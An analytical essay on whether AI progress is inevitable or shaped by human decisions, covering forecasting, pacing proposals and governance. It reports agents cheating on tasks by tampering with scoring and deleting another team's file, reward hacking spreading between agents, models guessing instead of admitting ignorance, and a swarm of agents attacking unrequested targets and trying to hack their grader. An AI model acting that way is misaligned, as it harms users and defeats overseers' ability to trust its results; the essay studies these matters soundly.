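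The history fits Babbage very well and also fits the photograph sorters, but it fits AlphaZero badly, which learned chess without human games. It also seems to predict that machines would first take over jobs that managers had already broken into routines. But hotels still employ people for one such job, cleaning rooms, while AI proves theorems that no manager could have divided into steps.

### Evans's two papers

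James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 paper on cultural technology and the 2026 essay with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, which places AI in a sequence of evolutionary transitions. The essay cites the earlier paper to support its claim that it is human social intelligence that moves into machines. Both reject the idea of a single superintelligent mind, and both compare AI with institutions such as bureaucracies. The continuity claim and the cultural account are compatible, because if language and writing belong to the evolution of human intelligence, as Evans and colleagues hold, then a technology made from writing can belong to it too.

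The two papers conflict over agency. In 2025 Evans and his co-authors called it a fundamental misconception to treat large models as intelligent agents. A year later he and his new co-authors described agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, and they expected most of the minds in a future society to be non-biological. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, his former co-authors Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

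The papers can be partly reconciled if the first is read as being about models and the second about systems built from them, since the 2025 paper allows that other kinds of AI might one day be agents. That reading doesn't explain why the essay finds a society of debating perspectives inside a single model. Evans seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, during a year in which agents improved a great deal.

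The papers are similar on contingency. Farrell and colleagues describe many possible paths, each with its own mix of technology and choices. Evans and colleagues call their vision evolutionary but leave open whether people will build the institutions it needs.

### Similar ability, different conduct

Current models offer a rough test of how much training choices matter. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied on its broad index of capability. Models differ much more in how they behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked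 to free space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

These results only weakly support the conclusion that capability converges while conduct depends on the company. The range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent covers models of very different ability, and the two models that tied on capability are only about three percentage points apart on conduct. Even that gap is uncertain, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5, which has the same average as Fable 5.2, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The tie is also weak evidence of convergence, because it involves only two models,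 and the companies behind them are far from independent and aim at many of the same benchmarks.

Models differ more clearly in how often they guess. For questions that a model didn't answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often it gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know." In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are strong models, although the firm ran some of them at different levels of effort.

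A small change in training could produce differences like these. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points, where the people who design the training choose c. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by guessing if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 0, it should always guess. If c is 1, it should guess only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and if c is 3, only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

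The guessing figures are also evidence against any simple ranking of companies by conduct. Astra cheated least of all the models Gray Swan tested, but guessed most often of these four. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. A company can evidently train a model to behave well in one way without making it behave well in others.

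Rates also differ between models from the same company. Google's range in the table, from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, is almost as wide as the range across all companies, so Google's values can't explain it by themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash is older and cheaper than Neon, and its age, its size and the effort Google put into training its behaviour could all have contributed to the difference. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. If customers dislike agents that cheat, every company may end up with a low rate, and conduct would then be converging as well, but later than capability.

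Britain's AI Security Institute tested five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises in July 2026. All five cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the test. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on the particular training techniques and not on capability alone. That judgement is reasonable, but outsiders cannot see most of what the companies did in training.

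The setting in which a model is deployed also affects how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. People who deploy agents can therefore change a model's cheating rate without retraining it.

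To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and test them all in the same settings. Research Anthropic published in August 2026 addresses this question more directly than any comparison of finished products. Faisal reports that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

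## What each view implies for forecasting

If AI progress follows from general conditions, such as cheaper computation and a large market for anything intelligent, a forecaster can extend past trends and ignore most of the news. If it follows from decisions, past trends only show what people have chosen so far, so the forecaster has to ask who will pay for the next model, who could stop them, and where the chips will come from.

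Believing that AI is inevitable isn't enough to make a forecast. Barnett and colleagues allow for delays, so their view is compatible with all work being automated by 2035 or by 2135.

### Extending a line

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI progress, combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the record would have risen from 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same.

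Anyone who extended the earlier trend in the summer of 2024 would also have underestimated later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, on which models get five attempts to write working code without tools, showed no acceleration.

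Both views can explain the break. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in September 2024 after choosing to invest in the method. DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later, so the break would probably have come soon even without OpenAI, although DeepSeek already knew that the method worked. Anyone forecasting the break from developers' decisions would have needed to know about an unreleased project.

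Total revenue growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose two companies start with 90 and 10 percent of the market and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Whether the total keeps accelerating depends on whether the faster company can still grow tenfold a year once it makes up most of the market.

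Extrapolation involves judgement even when the data are simple. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the gain over working without AI doubled about every two months. After correcting for one unusually strong model, the forecasters put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and one of them used 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower progress. They think AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding when the speed-up reaches about 20 times. Starting from 4 times, that would take about 5, 9 or 13 months, depending on the doubling time.

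### Five developers and one supply of chips

A simple model shows how much a single decision can matter. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent yearly chance of reaching some capability. If their chances are independent and stay constant, then:

average wait = 1/(nλ)

The average wait is 1/(nλ) years, where n is the number of developers and λ is each one's chance of success per year. With five developers and a λ of 0.1, the average wait is 1/(5 × 0.1), or two years. If one of them closes, it rises to 1/(4 × 0.1), or two and a half years.

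If all five stay open but the supply of chips halves, and each developer's chance halves with it, the average wait becomes 1/(5 × 0.05), or four years. Losing half of this shared input delays the capability four times as long as losing one company. A forecaster who uses this model should therefore pay more attention to chip production than to events at any single company.

The result depends heavily on the developers being independent. They would not be independent if some of each developer's 10 percent came from discoveries that reach all five at once, such as a newly published network design.

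| Where each developer's 10 percent comes from | Average wait with five developers | With four | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own work only | 2 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Half its own work, half shared discoveries | 3.3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Shared discoveries only | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

If all five developers depend on shared discoveries, closing one does not delay the capability, because the other four still receive each discovery. Preventing or hiding a discovery would hold back all five. A forecaster who mistakenly treated the developers as independent would expect the capability after two years instead of ten.

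Developers also react to one another. If one closes and the other four take over its chips and engineers, each one's chance might rise to 12.5 percent, and the average wait would still be two years. If the four had been hurrying only to keep up with it, they might slow down, with each one's chance falling to 9 percent and the average wait growing to 2.8 years. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. If the statement is right, the companies' decisions are far from independent, and one company's choice could matter much less or much more than the basic model implies.

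Assuming a constant yearly chance also leaves out accumulated work. If reaching the capability takes a known amount of work and the leading developer is three months ahead, removing that developer delays the capability by three months, while removing any other developer causes no delay.

### Six weeks and two or three days

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

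The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, got a much smaller figure for the effect on the world. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the project's model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the pause.

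Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead, which is measured in months, and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model. But the estimate comes from modeling AI research, and nobody has observed the effect. If rivals responded by pausing too, the delay would be longer.

A restriction that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its forecast, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because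 researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The same forecasters think people could achieve much more by acting together. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development, and it has proposed delaying it until 2040. The group thus treats superintelligence as inevitable but thinks its date depends greatly on human decisions.

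### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

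Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

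Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even the published figures depend partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

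Data from OpenAI point in the same direction. The company published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over about the past year. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on benchmarks, so tuning a model to benchmarks can't explain the change. It also omits gains from later training.

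Forecasts depend heavily on the chosen rate. Starting from 174 in November 2026, a best score that rises 14 points a year reaches 200 in about September 2028. If it rises 1.9 times as fast, it reaches 200 in about November 2027. METR's evidence supports a rate above the old trend, but a forecaster who applies Anthropic's speed-up to the whole industry assumes that other companies are speeding up by the same amount.

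Acceleration is also consistent with both views. Models that help build better models could be a general feature of AI development, but Anthropic had to decide to use its models that way, and a waiting period would weaken the effect.

### A trend that people kept on schedule

Moore's law looks like the best example in favor of forecasting by extending a past trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The industry then kept roughly to that pace for about forty years, through recessions and many changes of leadership.

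The regularity of Moore's law was partly deliberate, and Moore called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the 1990s American chip companies began publishing a roadmap of what each generation of chips would require and when. A new generation needs finer printing machines, purer chemicals and new design software, all from different firms. A firm that is ready too early has nobody to sell to, and one that is late loses customers, so each aims for the date when it expects the others to be ready.

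Keeping to the schedule also became much more expensive. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic study which found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry made up for this with enormous increases in labour and capital. If it had put only its 1971 effort into research that was as unproductive as in 2014, each doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. (With less research all along, fewer of the easy ideas would have gone, so the actual slowdown would have been milder.)

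Coordination can sustain a trend only if the trend is physically possible. Airlines could have agreed to double the speed of their aircraft every two years, but after ten years the aircraft would have had to fly about as fast as a satellite. Moore's law lasted because chips had a lot of room to shrink before reaching physical limits, and because people decided to pay for the work and agreed on the dates.

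AI developers have a similar curve to plan around. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. When companies buy more chips because they expect the loss to keep falling, their spending helps make the forecast come true. Forecasters should therefore consider companies' budgets as well as the curve. The curve could also help developers coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits on loss until they can better understand and monitor their models.

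### When research gets harder

Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. He accepts that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth can accelerate for long enough. Good ideas usually become harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

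His objection and METR's findings concern two sides of the same calculation. Suppose AI improves in equal steps. Each step makes the next one d times as hard but multiplies the research effort available by e, because better AI does more of the research. Then:

time for the next step = time for the last step × d/e

If d is 2 and e is 1.5, each step takes a third longer than the one before, and progress slows. If d is 1.5 and e is 2, each step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first step then takes a year, the total time for any number of steps never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.75), or four years. A modest change in d or e can turn a slowdown into an explosion, so a forecaster who knows only that both numbers are greater than 1 can't predict which will happen.

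Neither number has to stay constant. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to human population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that date a little over eight billion people were alive. The curve had fitted past growth well, but birth rates fell as societies changed.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is good evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it has little bearing on Thorstad's claim, which concerns growth that continues until AI is thousands of times more capable. The amount of computation evolution used doesn't help much either, because it gives at best a loose limit on how much a search might need and doesn't show how quickly research gets harder.

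### Capability and its effects

Forecasting AI's effects on hospitals, courts or wages takes more than forecasting its capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will overcome these human and organisational obstacles. Two of them had earlier written *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies in this sense, even though they changed the world.

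Suppose a hospital could safely hand a task over to AI after one more year of AI progress, followed by six years of new rules, record systems and staff training. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the total falls from seven years to six and a half. If AI could also write the rules and rebuild the record systems, the total might fall much further. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the determinists on this point.

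Their view seems weakest where little is outside the developer's control. A company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, and a mathematician can use a new proof as soon as somebody checks it. Their view is stronger for ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee.

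Someone can believe that AI continues the history of life without expecting it to transform society quickly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports Agüera y Arcas's warning that AI is advancing faster than political, economic and legal institutions were designed to handle. A forecaster could, without contradiction, extend trends to predict AI's capabilities and study institutions to predict the effects of those capabilities.

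### Observations that would favour each view

A long pause by a leading developer would be a good test, provided that forecasters wrote down the trend beforehand. If the best score kept to that trend while the company paused for a year, general conditions would look more important. If the score fell seven points behind a trend of 14 points a year, the pause would have delayed overall progress by about six months. The reason for the delay would matter too, since rivals might have slowed down by choice or because they had relied on the paused company's ideas.

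If spending on AI halved and capability kept rising at the old rate, that would count against the decision-based view. If capability rose more slowly but still improved by the same amount for each tenfold increase in computation, it would still follow its trend in computation but no longer its trend over calendar years. Forecasters who hold either view could then claim some success.

The best evidence for convergence would be similar capabilities appearing within a year or so of each other among developers who couldn't read one another's papers, use one another's models or buy the same chips. That would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic and OpenAI matching each other again. Gaps of ten years would suggest that the timing depended on local choices.

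A forecast of faster growth also needs a threshold. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and experienced forecasters about a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress, which would mean that each year brought roughly as much improvement as three earlier years. Sustaining that rate for several years would be strong evidence against Thorstad's doubts. A brief speedup followed by a slowdown, despite more AI researchers and chips, would support them.

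The period after models met ordinary employers' standards would test the view of Kapoor and colleagues. If most organisations then took ten years to reorganise their work, institutions would have limited the pace of change, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. If most reorganised within a year because AI handled the reorganisation too, the bottlenecks would have been much weaker than Kapoor and colleagues think.

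## What each view implies for governance

Restraint is pointless if, as Barnett and colleagues believe, AI's future is already fixed. They argue that machines that replace workers are coming anyway, so the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for somebody else to build them.

Even if the forecast that AI will arrive is right, it doesn't follow that restraint is pointless. Medicine is worthwhile even though every patient eventually dies, because it affects how long people live and how much they suffer. Restraint would be pointless only if it couldn't improve anything about AI's arrival, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will arrive.

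### What the completion conjecture leaves open

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sets out the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is "possible" in this sense if it is compatible with physical laws and the limits of materials.

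The conjecture doesn't require research to follow any particular path. If nobody funds a capability now, Bostrom expects people to reach it later by another route, or to find that better instruments and general knowledge have made it achievable with a tiny effort. He accepts that he could be wrong, since a capability might be possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that the rapid growth of recent centuries may be an anomaly and may level off. Slow growth wouldn't refute the conjecture, which has no deadline, but it could put some capabilities thousands of years away.

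Even if the conjecture is true, Bostrom says, the results may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, the laws and customs around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. People might also obtain a capability and never use it. Suppose a single company in one civilisation builds and owns superhuman AI in 2030, before anyone knows how to control it. Another civilisation builds it in 2070, under public supervision and after forty years of safety research. Most people would much rather live in the second civilisation, even though the conjecture is equally true of both.

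Restraint can be valuable even if AI is certain to arrive. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent when AI arrives in five years and 10 percent when it arrives in fifteen, waiting ten years halves the risk. But waiting could also delay life-saving treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Barnett and colleagues think automating research could extend billions of lives.

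Extra time reduces the risk only if people can use it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now. He compares studying the risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, so he thinks another year or two could make AI much safer.

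### If we do not, others will

People who build something they consider dangerous often say that others would build it anyway. They may mean that staying out would change nothing, or that they are not to blame for taking part.

A developer's decision to stay out of a technology sometimes changes almost nothing. For example, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was essential to the proof that VP ≠ VNP, since each had one. But if a developer stays out of a dangerous technology, others might build it later or more carelessly, and if it enters, they might hurry because they have a new competitor.

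In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay, RogerDearnaley defends the company's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping would be a bad bet if AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If it takes part, the chance of a good outcome is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.65, compared with 0.6 if it drops out and its rivals carry on as before. But if its rivals would respond by slowing down enough to raise their own chance to 0.7, dropping out is better, even though Anthropic is the most careful company in the example. One company's effect on its rivals can be large, as when OpenAI, whose founders wanted to beat Google, made AI arrive sooner.

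The argument about blame also has problems. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who judges actions only by their results should probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the important fact that George himself would be doing work that goes against what he cares about most.

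Even someone who cares only about results should be suspicious when every company says that another would have built the same thing anyway. If five companies each build a dangerous machine, and each is right that the other four would have done so without it, no single company made the difference, yet together they caused all the harm. The excuse also covers only what others would have done. A company that skips its safety tests can't defend itself by saying that a rival would have built a similar model, unless the rival would have skipped the tests too.

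Drago holds that people remain responsible whatever their incentives. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov's choice mattered partly because nobody else was making it, whereas a company can usually replace an engineer who resigns. Drago answers that leading AI researchers are very hard to replace, and cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to one of them. He is probably right about a few people for now, though their scarcity will matter less as AI does more of the research.

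### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Robert Merton, who studied multiple discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. A belief that nobody will slow down can work in the same way. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, with these payoffs for either one:

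| This company's choice | If the other slows down | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a company thinks the other company will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Slowing down is better whenever p is above 0.5. If both companies put the chance at 60 percent, both will slow down, and if both put it at 40 percent, both will race. In either case, the outcome will seem to confirm what they believed.

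If the payoff for racing alone were 4 instead of 2, a company would do better by racing whatever it expected the others to do. More trust would then make no difference, and only changing the payoffs would help, for example with a heavy fine for racing. The 1,386 AI employees who described pressure not to slow down alone could have been describing either situation. The difference matters because a promise could be enough if the payoff is 2, but enforcement is needed if it is 4.

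In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as inevitable, but he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. These views are consistent because AI's outcome could still be open even if its arrival is not. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that the essay rules out most attempts to slow down because others will go ahead regardless. The belief that others will go ahead can also be self-fulfilling. By September, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

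### Cloning, reactors, bombs and encryption

Barnett and colleagues propose that people may delay or regulate a technology that gives its users quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but won't give it up. Drago thinks this claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that any technology people did give up offered no decisive advantage. The defenders could avoid this problem by judging a technology's advantage before they know whether people gave it up.

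Human cloning fits the rule least well. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues respond that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is a fair explanation, since a cloned physicist would need a long education before doing research. Still, restraining AI for a generation would be a major achievement.

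They consider nuclear power easy to restrain because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job. Drago uses energy to argue the opposite. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so people invested in renewable energy until it could compete. Electricity from new solar farms became almost 90 percent cheaper in the decade after 2009. The availability of substitutes therefore depends partly on what people decide to fund. But the change took decades, and fossil fuels still produce more than half of the world's electricity.

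Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test of restraint, because nothing else has the same destructive power, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. A critic can call the same history a partial success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence and expense explain some of this, but restraint probably affected which countries had the bomb and how many warheads they kept, even though it failed to prevent the bomb.

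Restraint failed more clearly with encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the government read protected messages. Officials investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad, but never charged him. Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years. Anyone with a computer could copy the software at almost no cost.

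These four cases can't show how often restraint succeeds in general, because people remember failed controls on famous technologies but may forget technologies that were quietly abandoned. The cases do suggest some features that make restraint easier.

| Feature that helps restraint | Example | How AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes exist | Gas can replace nuclear power | Poorly for general systems, better for narrow tasks |
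| The advantage comes slowly | A clone takes decades to grow up | Poorly, since a new model can be useful at once |
| Production needs scarce, visible inputs | Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium | Well for training the largest models, less well for running them |
| Copying is difficult | Encryption software was easy to copy | Well while the weights stay private, very poorly after release or theft |
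| Outsiders can check compliance | Instruments can detect nuclear tests | Partly, since large data centres are easy to see but the work inside them isn't |
| Most people object to it | Few people want cloned babies | Partly, since many people who fear AI also use it |

Controlling chips also becomes less effective over time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods were halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching the performance of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years and $240,000 in eight, even if chips got no cheaper. AI's scores therefore support rules that delay the most capable models and set conditions on them, rather than a permanent ban, which would be much harder to maintain.

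### Two policies from evolution

People who see AI as part of evolution don't agree on what to do about it. Evans and colleagues expect enormous numbers of AI agents to live and work among people, and want institutions for such a society. Developers now rely heavily on human feedback to correct their models, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They want roles and rules for AI similar to those of a court, which works because everybody knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror may do, whoever fills each role. They also want governments to run AI systems that check those of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's system, for example, might look for discrimination in a company's hiring algorithm.

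Evans and colleagues doubt policies meant to stop a single superintelligence, because it may never exist. That is a good reason not to rely on such policies alone, but precautions against an unlikely disaster can still be worthwhile, as with fire insurance. Many of the same measures, such as safety tests and protection against theft, would also help with large groups of smaller systems. These groups can also be dangerous. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them.

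AI systems also make poor checks on one another if they share weaknesses. If three auditors each miss one violation in ten, all three will miss the same violation only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but might do so one time in ten if they are copies of one model. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies use similar training and alignment techniques, which may fail in many systems at once.

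Müller and colleagues want people to keep directing how AI evolves, as a breeder would. They propose controlling when AI can replicate, treating variants of a model like genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. An agent might then need a permit to start a copy of itself, and a laboratory might have to register and contain a modified model much as it would a modified virus.

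The two policies conflict over agents that copy themselves. Evans and colleagues think agents can tackle hard problems by sharing the work among their copies. Requiring a person to approve every copy would make this far too slow. Regulators could compromise by allowing exact copies that shut down when the task ends, since these leave no modified descendants for selection to act on. The two groups would still disagree about lasting, modified copies, and establishing that AI continues the history of life wouldn't settle that dispute.

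### Three policies from contingency

Writers who think human choices determine AI's course have proposed redirecting research, changing incentives and halting some lines of work. Drago wants researchers to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones mature. He also wants AI that keeps people useful, such as assistants that are trained on one person's knowledge and act in that person's interest, models that small groups can run themselves, and systems that are superhuman in only one field.

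Drago would change incentives through early investment, as happened with solar power. Many products get cheaper as people make more of them. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20 percent, ten doublings cut it by about 89 percent, so a subsidy can make an uncompetitive technology competitive. But solar panels and coal plants are different machines, whereas an AI that helps an accountant and one that replaces her may be the same model with different instructions, so making that model cheaper would help both uses. Drago co-founded a company that builds personal models, so he has a commercial interest in his conclusion, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs.

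His proposals also conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, because nobody can control how models reproduce if thousands of small groups run and modify their own.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants speed limits to prevent models from building better models without human guidance. Such rules are meant to ensure that safety improvements come before new capabilities, which doesn't require blocking any capability forever. The completion conjecture doesn't determine which comes first.

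### Six weeks in San Francisco and a declaration in Paris

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks and the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, were a modest test of these ideas in November 2026. Amodei still calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable, and Ortutay quotes his reasons, including the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

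The delay is evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a leading company from waiting. Amodei announced it eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion from investors who presumably wanted growth. But waiting six weeks is far from giving up a technology. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his reasoning, American companies can't wait much longer than that unless Chinese developers wait too.

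The forecast that the delay gains the world only a few days also leaves out one of the delay's purposes, which is to improve security. Better security makes the model's weights harder to steal, and a theft would remove one of the main features that make AI possible to restrain. Outsiders will struggle to tell how real the delay is. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic may simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training. Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which could help answer such questions.

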